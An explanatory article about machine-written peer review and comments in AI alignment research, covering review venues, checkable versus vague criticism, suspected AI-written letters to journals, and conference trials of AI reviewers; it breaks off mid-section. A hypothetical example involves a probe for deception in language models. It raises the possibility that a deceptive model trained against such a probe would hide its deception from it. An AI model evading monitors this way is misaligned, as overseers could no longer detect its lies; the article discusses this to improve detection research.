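# Machine-written peer commentary and the reliability of AI safety research review

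## How alignment research is reviewed and where machine-written comments enter

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems, including ones more capable than today's, act on people's values and intentions. The work ranges from experiments on existing models to mathematical theories of agents and arguments about how future systems might behave. Like other researchers, alignment researchers rely on peer review, in which specialists read and criticise one another's work and advise on whether others should trust it.

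Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, can now write criticism of research within minutes. This criticism can sound equally expert whether it rests on a close reading of the work or on hardly any reading at all, so authors, editors and readers need a way to tell which criticism to trust. Strictly, a review is a written assessment that a conference or journal has requested. Any other criticism of research, such as a forum reply or a letter to a journal, is a comment. Either one is machine-written if an LLM composed most of it, rather than polishing what a person had written.

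### What review is for

A reviewer who works through a proof or an experimental design may find mistakes the author missed. Review also improves work that is basically sound, because authors rewrite unclear passages and add comparisons with earlier literature when a reviewer asks.

Review also draws attention to manuscripts. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a progress report on the proceedings of an alignment conference, treats researcher time as the scarce resource in academic discussion, and values review partly because it pushes someone to carefully read a manuscript that others might neglect or skim. Finally, review certifies results to outsiders, such as a funder who cannot judge a theorem about neural networks but can at least see that a journal accepted it.

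A machine-written review can serve some of these purposes without serving others. An LLM may well find a real mistake in the algebra, which helps the author. But if no person read the paper, acceptance no longer assures readers that at least one person read it carefully, which was part of what acceptance used to mean.

### Who comments, and what a comment can decide

The author submits the work, and a reviewer assesses it and recommends a decision. At a conference, an area chair oversees the reviews of a batch of papers and recommends a decision on each; a journal editor does similar work. Forums instead have moderators, who enforce the site's standards and can reject contributions.

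| Venue | Who comments | Named? | What a comment can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conference | Assigned reviewers, many of them authors of other submissions | Usually hidden from authors, known to the organisers | Feeds directly into acceptance or rejection |
| Journal | Experts whom the editor invites | Usually hidden from authors, known to the editor | Feeds into acceptance, revision or rejection |
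| Workshop | Reviewers whom the organisers recruit | Usually hidden from authors | A place on the programme, seldom a formal publication |
| Preprint or laboratory report | Anyone who cares to | Varies | Nothing formally; authors may revise |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Account holders | Real name or pseudonym | Nothing formally; may sway readers, votes and the author |

Machine learning conferences review full papers, and researchers in the field often rank them as high as journals or higher. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran its 2026 meeting. It had 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs, with 251 senior area chairs supervising the area chairs and four program chairs overseeing the whole process. Some reviewers had accepted an invitation, while the conference required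 others to review because they had submitted papers. ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%. With about fourteen submissions each, area chairs can hardly reread every paper closely enough to test every review. In a close case, a confident review with a low score may be enough to get a paper rejected.

Journals pick reviewers for each paper, but the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, say this often fails to produce better matches for alignment work. They describe established journals as slow, expensive, conservative and unfamiliar with the alignment literature, and the conferences' pool of reviewers as "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". The founders are describing their competitors and offer no measurements. The organisers of the ILIAD proceedings, a forerunner of the journal, had similar problems. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that the first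 issue, nine workshop papers, took more than eight months, and that people often reviewed work outside their expertise because each submitter was randomly assigned two reviews. The Alignment Journal has since begun to invite selected authors to submit, with "action editors" in the area chair's role.

Workshops are smaller meetings, often attached to a conference. The fact sheet for NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, lists 63 workshops across its two sites (NeurIPS, 2025). Workshops sometimes attract strong alignment work, but the Alignment Journal's founders consider their quality filters poor. A workshop paper also does little for a career, so a bad review there harms the author less.

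Much alignment research reaches readers without going through any of these venues. Authors post preprints (papers made public before or without formal review), and AI companies publish technical reports on their own sites. Any criticism comes after publication, so it cannot block a paper, and authors do not have to answer it. A few papers get deep scrutiny, but the rest, in the Alignment Journal's assessment, often get no deep expert review.

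The forums are something between a seminar and a journal. LessWrong is a public discussion site on which alignment is a major subject, and the Alignment Forum is a more selective site that the same team runs on the same database. The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018. Its founders thought an online forum more promising than a conference or journal because it allowed faster and more comprehensive peer review, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The Alignment Forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, gives a membership of 50 to 100 as of about 2021. Members post and comment directly, and they can promote other people's contributions from LessWrong. Submissions from non-members go into a queue, and the forum promises a decision within three days and at least a sentence of explanation for a refusal. In the meantime the post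 or comment appears on LessWrong, where anyone can read and discuss it, so a refusal limits its prominence but does not keep it from the public.

Machine-written text can enter at any of these points, though the harm differs. An author cannot ignore an assigned review, however empty, because the area chair will weigh it and expects a reply. Anyone may ignore an empty forum comment, but large numbers of them waste time because somebody has to read each one to find out that it is empty. The person best able to tell is usually a researcher whose time would be better spent on other work.

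### More papers than reviewers can comfortably read

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, a rise of 277%. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about double the previous year's number. Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations at 60,000 in a social-media post, and relayed another researcher's statement that this exceeded all the conference's earlier years combined.

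Organisers have responded by enlarging the pool of reviewers. The association's programme committee tripled to 28,000 members in a year. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, roughly one for each submission, so if each paper gets four reviews, each reviewer must write about four on average. Conferences can recruit more reviewers by requiring authors to serve, but that does not make the reviewers more experienced.

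Verma points out that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, almost always without pay, and are tempted to automate it. A reviewer with several dense papers, a deadline and no public credit can ask an LLM to explain a method, tidy a paragraph or, with no more effort, write the whole review. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, workload was one of the common reasons for forbidden uses of LLMs at ICML. LLMs also help people write papers, so they may be adding to reviewers' workload as well as relieving it. Verma notes that the flood of submissions coincides with better LLMs, but AI research has also expanded over the same years, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the increase is due to LLMs.

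### Why alignment may be more exposed

All of machine learning faces this pressure, but alignment also has a shortage of people able to judge the work. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *an alignment journal coming soon*, attribute gaps in the field's peer review partly to a lack of suitable reviewers for some kinds of research. If only one competent reviewer is available, there may be no good review to contradict a hollow one. The shortage is worse for conceptual and theoretical work than for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The organisers of the ILIAD proceedings generally avoid interpretability papers because they think good venues for them already exist.

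Such work also has few settled methods. The Alignment Forum calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on which problems to work on or how to solve them. In an established experimental science, a reviewer can object that a study lacks a control group, and everyone understands why that matters. An alignment reviewer may instead dispute whether the problem was worth posing, or whether the author's concepts fit it. These objections can be the most important, but they are also the easiest to imitate, because a fluent writer can produce similar ones after reading only the abstract.

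A paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson in the ILIAD proceedings shows how much a quick test can leave open. Its theorem states when the outputs of wide neural networks with random initial settings are nearly independent of one another. The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, must be nonlinear and must average to zero over normally distributed inputs. A mathematician can check the proof. But the paper also offers such networks as a setting for a conjecture, roughly that if a network has a certain very rare property, then some concise fact about its structure explains why. Dunbar and Aaronson argue that this gives interpretability research a concrete objective, since a full explanation of a network ought to account for such surprising properties. Proving the theorem doesn't establish that the objective is a good one, so a reviewer has to judge that, and readers have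 to decide whether to trust the reviewer's judgment.

Africa (2026) makes this point more generally in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, arguing that AI can help brainstorm formalisations (precise versions of a vague worry about AI), but that a person must still decide whether a formalisation captures the right worry. In March 2026, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months, though this was one researcher's forecast and models have improved a good deal since. Review would still be difficult even if a model judged such questions well, because a reader with no quick test would struggle to tell its good judgements from plausible bad ones.

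In the comments on *an alignment journal coming soon*, a reader asked whether the new journal would take speculative philosophy, and conceded that reviewers would find it especially hard to judge. The cautious reply was that a journal can review a subject well only if it has a good editor for it, and that even a slight reputation for lacking rigor could damage a new venue.

Alignment also attracts many people from outside its institutions. MATS (2026), an analysis of admissions to an AI safety research fellowship, reports about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS states in a later call for applications that the programme is open to technical researchers with no machine learning experience. Some rejected applicants presumably continue on their own, and the Alignment Forum recommends that outsiders start on LessWrong. LessWrong's moderators already receive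 many AI essays and papers every day and lack the time to review them all thoroughly, according to one of the site's rejection notices. LessWrong has also reported a growing number of posts and comments that look machine-written, and it bars first-time writers from submitting AI text.

Several of the field's contributors started on LessWrong without any institution behind them, so newcomers are not in themselves a problem. But a moderator who doesn't recognize a name has only the text to judge by, and polished prose used to be at least weak evidence of effort.

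### What may protect it

In a small field, an editor often knows who understands a question and can ask them directly. MATS's analysis suggests that people already rely on this kind of knowledge, since references from AI safety organisations were the strongest signal of selection among the kinds an applicant could supply. Such personal trust is hard to fake with generated text, but it does little to help capable people without connections, and it can easily become favouritism. It also helps little at a conference that assigns reviewers from a pool of thousands.

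The forums also keep long public records of argument. By the time the Alignment Forum was three years old, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. A reader can look up what a regular commenter has argued before and how well it stood up, or find that a seemingly new objection was answered years ago. Even pseudonymous commenters acquire reputations this way. Authors have no such history to consult when a criticism comes from an anonymous conference reviewer or a new forum account.

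Alignment researchers know LLMs well, and many of them study flattery, fabrication and bluffing in these systems. That ought to make them harder to impress with confident prose, but it is less clear how much it protects them. In the discussion under the policy that LessWrong adopted in 2025, one participant thought the site was still fairly good at recognising machine-written submissions but expected it to lose that ability within months. Another, who put Claude's share of their own thinking at 40 to 50%, reported that of two comments they had posted in a single thread, the one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes and the one written unaided had 1. This is only an anecdote, and the assisted comment may have been better, but readers who knew LLMs well had evidently not marked it down for its origin, if they noticed it.

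## What makes a criticism checkable

A reader who cannot tell who or what wrote a comment can still ask whether it offers anything to check. Anchored criticism names a specific claim or passage, says what is wrong with it, and gives a reader a way to find out whether the objection holds. Unanchored criticism sounds relevant but names no specific claim, or cites support that does not bear it out. (The psychological bias called anchoring has nothing to do with this use of the word.)

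Researchers who study peer review have measured similar things under other names. In *Automatic Analysis of Substantiation in Scientific Peer Reviews*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) examined "substantiation", or whether evidence supports the claims in a review. Experts labelled 550 reviews from natural language processing conferences, and the team used the labels to train a program that picks out claims and the evidence offered for them.

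More recent scoring guides separate two parts of the idea. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) grades a comment's grounding from 1 to 5. A comment scores 1 if it identifies no particular part of the paper, 3 if the problem is clear but the place is not, and 5 if both are clear. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) grades verifiability, or whether the comment supplies the examples, explanations or references that authors need to follow its reasoning. Anchored criticism scores well on both scales. "The error bars in Figure 2 are misleading" scores well only on grounding, because it identifies the figure and the problem but doesn't explain why the error bars are misleading.

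### Three comments on one paper

Suppose a paper claims that a probe can detect deception in a language model. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, which are the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. The paper reports that its probe tells deceptive answers from honest ones 96% of the time on 1,000 test conversations, and its data and code are public. The paper and the three comments that follow are invented.

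> Your test conversations use the same 40 scenario templates as your training conversations (see the template column in the data file). The probe may just have learned which templates call for lying. I kept ten templates out of training and re-ran your script, and accuracy on those ten fell to 61%.

This comment is anchored and right. A reader can open the data file and see within a minute that the templates overlap. Re-running the script with ten templates held out might take half an hour. If the accuracy is again near 61%, the paper has a serious problem.

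> According to your data section, 95% of the conversations are honest. A probe that always answered "honest" would score 95%, so your 96% is barely an improvement.

This criticism is anchored and wrong. Its reasoning would be fine if the premise were true, but the data section gives 95% as the share of honest conversations in the raw pool. The test set drawn from that pool has 500 honest and 500 deceptive conversations, so a probe that always answered "honest" would score 50%. A reader can confirm the error in about two minutes, and the authors can answer the criticism in one sentence.

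> This is a promising direction, but the probe may be tracking superficial correlates of deception rather than deception itself, and it is unclear whether the results will generalise to more capable models. The paper should discuss the literature on the limits of probing in more depth.

This comment is unanchored because it cites no page and proposes no test. To settle it, a reader would have to think up possible correlates and test them one by one, and finding nothing after five tries would still not refute it. The comment could appear unchanged under almost any paper about probes. It is also true, since the templates are a superficial correlate of this kind, but its writer did nothing to find that out, and the comment doesn't help the authors find it.

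### Truth, tone, authorship and importance

As these comments show, whether a criticism is anchored does not determine whether it is true. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) assessed such qualities separately in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study of reviews in the natural sciences. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether the correct ones were significant, and then whether those that were at least marginally significant came with enough evidence. Because the scientists did not rate the evidence for incorrect criticisms, the study cannot show how often these came with a good way to check them. To compare criticisms, the researchers also split each one into a target, an objection and the evidence for it. If one reviewer objects that a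 figure lacks error bars and another objects to its colours, their criticisms have the same target but different objections.

Tone is also separate from anchoring. "Equation 7 drops a minus sign, so everything after it is wrong" is anchored despite being curt, and the comment about superficial correlates is unanchored even though it is courteous. An LLM can make any comment courteous in seconds, so courtesy is weak evidence of how much work went into a comment.

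Anchoring also doesn't depend on whether a person wrote the comment. Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe an AI reviewer that criticised a paper on simulating molecules. The simulation repeatedly solves an equation involving a matrix, and the reviewer argued that this step could fail as the matrix grew. It quoted the paper's description of the step, the line of submitted code that passes the matrix on unaltered, and a warning in the software's documentation. It also reported triggering the failure with a small example, which a reader could repeat. People also write plenty of vague criticism. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) gives "You should address the lack of technical novelty in this paper" as an example of a comment that demands an action without explaining how to carry it out.

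Anchored criticism may also be trivial. A misspelled name in the third paragraph is easy to confirm but rarely matters. Importance seems to be harder to agree on than correctness, though the evidence is weaker than the raw agreement rates suggest. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, a second scientist rated the criticisms of 27 papers, and the two raters agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60%. Part of the gap comes from the scales. Significance had three grades and correctness had two, and most of the criticisms were correct, so two raters who nearly always chose "correct" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance agreement, gives similar values of 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer another correction, Gwet's AC1, which handles lopsided ratings better and gives 0.82 and 0.44.

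### What different kinds of support cost to check

How much work a reader must do to check a comment depends largely on the support it offers. The table lists kinds of support from the least work to check to the most, with rough guesses at how long each takes.

| Support | What a reader does | Time | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Runs a proof checker and reads the statement it verified | Minutes | Whether the formal statement matches the claim in dispute |
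| Runnable code | Runs it and compares the output | Minutes to an hour | Whether the code tests the right thing |
| Quoted passage | Finds the passage and reads around it | A few minutes | Whether the quotation is fair and the objection follows |
| Cited source | Obtains the source and looks for the point | Half an hour or more | Whether the source is itself right |
| Bare opinion | Works the question out independently | Hours, or no limit | Nearly everything |

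This order is approximate. Finding a quoted passage can be quicker than getting a stranger's code to run, but the reader must then judge whether the objection follows from the passage, while a program's output usually leaves less to argue about. "Formal proof" here means a proof in a language that a computer can check step by step. An ordinary proof in prose may take a specialist days to check. A critic of a theorem often needs only one counterexample, which a reader can test by working through a single case. This matters for alignment theory, where reviewers are scarce and proofs can be long.

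Checking a criticism is usually easier than producing it. The Alignment Journal relays Allen-Zhu and Xu's ranking of four tasks from hardest to easiest: writing a paper, reviewing one, auditing someone else's review, and arbitrating between a reviewer and an author who have both made their case. The journal's own plans for using AI at the first editorial screening also focus on problems that an editor can verify. But auditing is only easy if the review contains something to check. If it only states an opinion, the auditor has to redo the review.

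### When a comment is worth checking

A simple model shows why this cost matters so much. Let *p* be the chance that a comment is right, *v* the time that a real catch saves, and *c* the time it takes to check. The reader spends *c* whatever the result and saves *v* only if the comment is right, so checking pays on average when

*p* × *v* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *v*.

If a correct comment saves 120 minutes, one that takes 30 minutes to check is worth checking only if it has a better than 25% chance of being right. If checking takes 5 minutes, a little over 4% is enough. These numbers are illustrative, but even quite unpromising comments can be worth checking if each takes little time. On the same assumptions, the mistaken comment about the 95% was worth two minutes of checking to anyone who gave it even a 2% chance of being right.

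The effect grows with the number of comments. If twenty comments each have a 5% chance of being right, on average one of them is, and it saves the reader 120 minutes. Checking all twenty takes ten hours at 30 minutes each, but only 100 minutes at 5 minutes each, which leaves the reader 20 minutes ahead. So a forum can handle a lot of poor criticism if most of it is quick to check, whereas a few dozen vague comments can take up a researcher's week. It also helps if the first person to check a comment posts the result, so later readers don't have to repeat the work.

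Realistic values of *p* vary with the source. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, the scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer correct and 79% of those from its worst, with the AI reviewers in between. They judged 48% of the best human reviewer's criticisms and 36% of the worst's to be correct, highly significant and well supported. Both figures are above the 25% threshold. But journal editors had chosen these human reviewers for their expertise, and criticisms in an unsolicited letter or a comment from a new forum account may meet that standard much less often.

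The model assumes that checking gives a clear answer, but checking an unanchored comment often does not. It also leaves out readers who believe a false criticism without checking it, and the harm this does to the author.

### Letters that cite the author against himself

In 2025, Carlos Chaccour, a physician at the University of Navarra who works on malaria, received a criticism that its own citations did not support. Two days after he and the statistician Matthew Rudd published a malaria paper in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, an editor forwarded a letter raising "robust objections", according to *Letters to scientific journals surge as 'prolific debutante' authors likely use AI* (2025), a news report in *Science*. McGill University's Office for Science and Society gives the details in *Artificial Intelligence Sneaks Into Scientific Publications*. The letter accused Chaccour of overlooking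 an important paper that supposedly showed mosquitoes becoming resistant to ivermectin, the drug he was studying. Chaccour had written that paper himself, and it did not show this. The letter also cited another of his papers as evidence that ivermectin had failed to control malaria, which that paper did not show either.

The letter, which the journal did not publish, named its objections and gave references, but the references don't support it. A reader can find out that the comment about the 95% is wrong by looking up the data section, whereas a reader who looks up the letter's references still doesn't know whether mosquitoes become resistant to the drug. Chaccour saw the problem at once because he knew his own work. Anyone else would have had to obtain and read both papers, so the letter took more work to dismiss than an opinion with no references.

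The letter's author had published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025. Chaccour wondered how common this was, and investigated it with Arrondo and other colleagues in *Robot pen pals*, a November 2025 preprint. They downloaded the records of every letter to the editor in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, from 2005 to September 2025, more than 730,000 in all. They counted the letters per year, identified authors whose output had grown unusually fast, and calculated those authors' share of all letters. They also calculated the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure inequality and market concentration, to see whether a few people were writing a growing share of the letters.

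The yearly number of letters peaked in 2013, 2020 and 2023. Chaccour and colleagues link the first peak to a change in how the index records letters, the second to the pandemic, and the third to the spread of generative AI. The latest surge was especially strong among a small group of authors whose combined output rose from the bottom 5% in 2005–2022 to the top 5% in 2023–2025, largely displacing other writers. *Science* calls them "prolific debutantes" and, in its account of the preprint, reports that they made up 3% of authors active in 2023–2025 and wrote 22% of the letters.

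The timing of the surge is consistent with LLMs causing it, but the earlier peaks had nothing to do with LLMs, so letter counts can jump for other reasons. The study also selected authors for fast growth, which exaggerates the pattern somewhat. The two concentration measures are better evidence because they cover all letter writers, and they also rise sharply from 2023.

There is little direct evidence from the text of the letters. The team thought it too difficult to run an AI detector on so many letters, so it tested 81 by the author who had written to the journal about Chaccour's paper. *Science* reports that they averaged 80 on a 100-point scale of likely AI use, while 74 letters from the late 2000s by another prolific writer averaged zero. That makes AI use by this author very likely, but it is little evidence about the thousands of others. The preprint concludes only that the growth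 "seems attributable" to generative AI. That is a fair reading, and no other proposed explanation fits the date as well, but the study does not show what share of the letters LLMs wrote. It also counted letters without assessing their arguments, so it does not show how many were unanchored or wrong.

*An Emerging Issue in Journal Publishing* (Morley, Kost and colleagues, 2025), an editorial in the medical education journal *PRiMER*, describes an unusually critical letter that commented on limitations the original paper had already noted. The letter's writers had declared that they used no generative AI, but three detectors put the AI-written share at between 46% and 100%. The writers' public profiles listed nearly 100 highly critical letters across a broad range of fields. The letter's objections could be correct, and even easy to check, and still have almost no value because the paper had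 already made them (in the model's terms, *v* is close to zero).

Pandey (2026), in *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*, describes another common type, the reflexive statistical objection. These letters criticise wide confidence intervals in a study of a rare tumour, where few patients are available, or poor model fit in a study that only describes behaviour. Pandey co-authored the behavioural study and so is hardly neutral. The editorial warns that biostatisticians and other specialists in method also write many letters, for good reasons. It advises editors to treat a high number of letters only as a reason to look closer, and to drop the suspicion if a letter discusses the full text in detail or re-analyses the data.

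When a detector flags a letter to *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, editor-in-chief Seth Leopold asks the author for a quotation from each cited source that supports the claim, *Science* reports. This makes checking easier, because the editor can look for a sentence instead of reading a whole paper, and an author who never opened the source has to do so. Whoever wrote the letter about Chaccour's work could hardly have met this request honestly.

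The motive behind these letters applies only partly to alignment, because a letter counts as a publication and can help a career, while a forum comment usually does neither. But criticism is as easy to generate for a forum as for a journal, and a false reference wastes a reader's time in either place.

### Asking reviewers to be specific

Organisers can also try to get better criticism from the start. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial of this approach at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each selected review alongside the paper. It looked for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, then sent the reviewer suggestions. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, which authors and area chairs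 did not see. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

The organisers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as a control group. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received suggestions; the system classified most of the others as needing none. Among reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, against 9% in the control group. This difference slightly overstates the effect, because only the control group includes reviews good enough to need no feedback. Even so, the suggestions clearly prompted many revisions.

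Two AI researchers compared old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one 89% of the time. The sample included only revised reviews that had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions, so this figure describes reviewers who took the advice seriously. Revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that length biases people who judge reviews. The trial did not measure whether the revised criticisms were more often correct. Papers in the feedback group had a slightly higher acceptance rate, 32.3% against 30.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

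Such prompting worked better in some of the study's examples than in others. One reviewer objected that three theorems relied on "a strong assumption". When the system asked why that was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier papers on related algorithms that had results for cases where the assumption fails, and asked what prevented the authors from doing the same. The authors could look up those papers and respond. Another reviewer complained that a method for analysing images covered only classification. The system offered two sample questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted them into the review word for word. This made the comment more specific, but it did not show that the reviewer had thought any further about the paper.

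The system had to be certain, and to quote the relevant passage, before telling a reviewer that the paper already answered a question. It rarely made such comments, which Thakkar and colleagues attribute largely to this requirement. Requiring evidence of this kind keeps out unfounded objections, but probably some sound ones too.

### Doubts about a whole research direction

That drawback may be greatest for criticism that no quotation could support. A reviewer may think an entire line of research is a mistake, even though every paper in it is careful. In alignment, where researchers still disagree about which problems to work on, such a doubt can matter more than any error in a table. If editors and readers attend only to criticism tied to a quotation, they may end up with careful papers on the wrong questions. Some tests of AI reviewers already lean towards errors that are easy to verify.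 *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) scores review systems on whether they find contradictions inserted into papers.

A critic can anchor a criticism to a passage or to a premise on which the whole research direction depends, even if no paper states that premise. Research on deception probes, for example, may assume that a deceptive model will keep representing its deception in a form that a probe can read, even after developers start training the model against the probe. A critic who doubts this can say so and describe how to settle the question by training a small model against its probe and then testing whether the probe still catches new lies. This criticism is anchored, though checking it might take weeks.

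Criticism of conceptual work can also be checked, without an experiment. If a critic thinks a formal definition of "deception" misses what people worry about, they can describe a case that fits the definition but worries nobody, or a worrying case that the definition leaves out. A reader can think such a case through in ten minutes. Readers may still disagree about how much the case matters, but they will all be judging the same case.

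Weighing the time a check takes against the time it could save is less useful for an unanchored doubt. Ten researchers work roughly 20,000 hours in a year. If a sound objection could save all of that time, spending 40 hours checking it would break even at a 0.2% chance that it is right. By this reasoning, almost any attack on a large enough project deserves a week's attention, including one that an LLM produced from the abstract. The formula only helps if the reader has some independent estimate of *p*, the chance that the objection is right, and an unanchored doubt doesn't provide one.

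An experienced researcher's distrust of an approach can be valuable well before they can say which premise fails. Such a doubt is testimony, because the researcher offers it as their own belief and can be questioned about it. Readers can ask what lies behind it and look up how the researcher's earlier doubts turned out. A venue therefore has good reason to hear such doubts from someone who will answer questions about them, while still expecting commenters nobody knows to tie their criticism to something specific that readers can check.

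## How accurate and useful AI-written reviews are

A reviewer can tie every objection to a specific part of the paper and still be wrong about most of them, so we can only learn how good AI-written reviews are by testing them. A good review finds the paper's errors, avoids false claims, covers the whole paper, and judges how important and new the work is. A reviewer can do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, a reviewer who lists forty possible problems will probably find more real errors than one who lists four, but also make more false claims. A single overall score hides these differences, and studies that measure different qualities can seem to contradict each other when they don't.

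### One AI review for every paper

The largest trial so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The organisers added one AI review, labelled as such, to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI review appeared alongside at least two human reviews, gave no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewer. Area chairs and senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers went on to a second phase, where authors could reply to it.

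The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked in stages. It first converted each PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables, because GPT-5 had misread both in early tests. GPT-5 then examined the paper five times under separate instructions:

- **Story:** whether the paper poses a clear problem and its evidence supports the main claim.
- **Presentation:** whether a researcher can follow it.
- **Evaluations:** whether the comparisons, data and statistics are adequate.
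- **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs and algorithms hold up.
- **Significance:** how the work compares with closely related research.

Each stage received the results of the earlier ones. GPT-5 could run code in the evaluations and correctness stages, and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, reread the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as revealed author identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The reviews took less than a day to generate and cost under a dollar per paper. OpenAI, a conference sponsor, covered the cost.

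Authors, reviewers and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, 2,009 on AI ones and 3,825 on human ones. They rated their agreement with each statement from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). Human reviews did better on the other three, as respondents thought AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 54% called the AI reviews useful and 20% disagreed.

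These respondents were volunteers, and authors supplied 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rate reviews more harshly than committee members do, the pooled averages overstate how well the AI reviews did relative to the human ones. Biswas and colleagues also analyzed the groups separately and found larger differences among authors than among reviewers and committee members.

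### Finding errors

Nobody knows how many errors a paper contains, so a survey cannot show what share of them a review finds. Biswas and colleagues therefore planted errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They had an LLM edit the source files to make 783 altered versions, each with one new flaw, for example by removing an important comparison or misinterpreting the data. The AAAI-26 system reviewed every altered version, and an LLM judged whether the review had identified the planted flaw and pointed to the altered text. For comparison, the team generated reviews with a single prompt and no stages.

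| Kind of planted error | Number | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The staged system found about 50% more errors than the single prompt did. Someone who pastes a paper into a chatbot and posts the answer on a forum is using something closer to the single prompt, so the AAAI-26 system's results may be a poor guide to how useful such a comment is.

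Two people independently inspected 35 of the planted errors. They agreed that 22 deserved mention in a review, dismissed nine as minor and disagreed about four. They accepted six of the seven correctness errors in the sample but only three of the seven significance errors, so the 76% for correctness errors is much easier to interpret than the 45% for significance errors. The significance stage had caught 53% of the significance errors, but the final review left some of them out, which may sometimes have been the right decision.

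No human reviewers read the altered papers, so the benchmark cannot show whether people would have found more or fewer of the errors. It also does not penalize false alarms.

### False claims

Invented references, a well-known fault of earlier LLMs, were rare in the AI-written reviews at AAAI-26. Biswas and colleagues checked the 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found that none referred to a nonexistent paper and one gave the wrong venue for a real paper.

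The AI reviewers in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study were wrong more often than each paper's best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. Overall, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human's. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ statistically from the best human on this combined measure. The researchers told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine. This may explain part of GPT-5.2's lead, since a reviewer with a limit has to choose the best points.

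Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms occurred because the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread over a long paper and its supplements, or treated small issues as serious.

Publicly available reviewing tools differ widely in how many criticisms they make and how many of those are good. The web page for CMU Paper Reviewer, a tool from Kim, Yoon and colleagues' team, compares it with two others using an automated version of the scientists' criteria. By that measure, 95.5% of its criticisms are correct, significant and well supported, against 59.8% for Stanford Agentic Reviewer and 57.6% for OpenAIReview. But it makes only 4.7 criticisms per paper, against 11.1 for Stanford Agentic Reviewer and 18.6 for OpenAIReview. An author therefore gets about 4.5 good criticisms and almost no bad ones from CMU Paper Reviewer, and about 10.7 good and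 7.9 bad from OpenAIReview. The longer list might well suit an author revising a draft, but not an area chair with fourteen papers to handle.

### A comparison with well-paid experts

King and Worthington (2026) report the most favourable result for AI reviews in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used papers from rapidPeer, a service run from Harvard University that reviews academics' drafts before they submit them to a journal. The service pays its reviewers well and asks them to read the entire paper and be helpful. The study covers 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026, and includes statistical studies, formal models and purely qualitative research. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about their review, 88% rated its quality high or very high.

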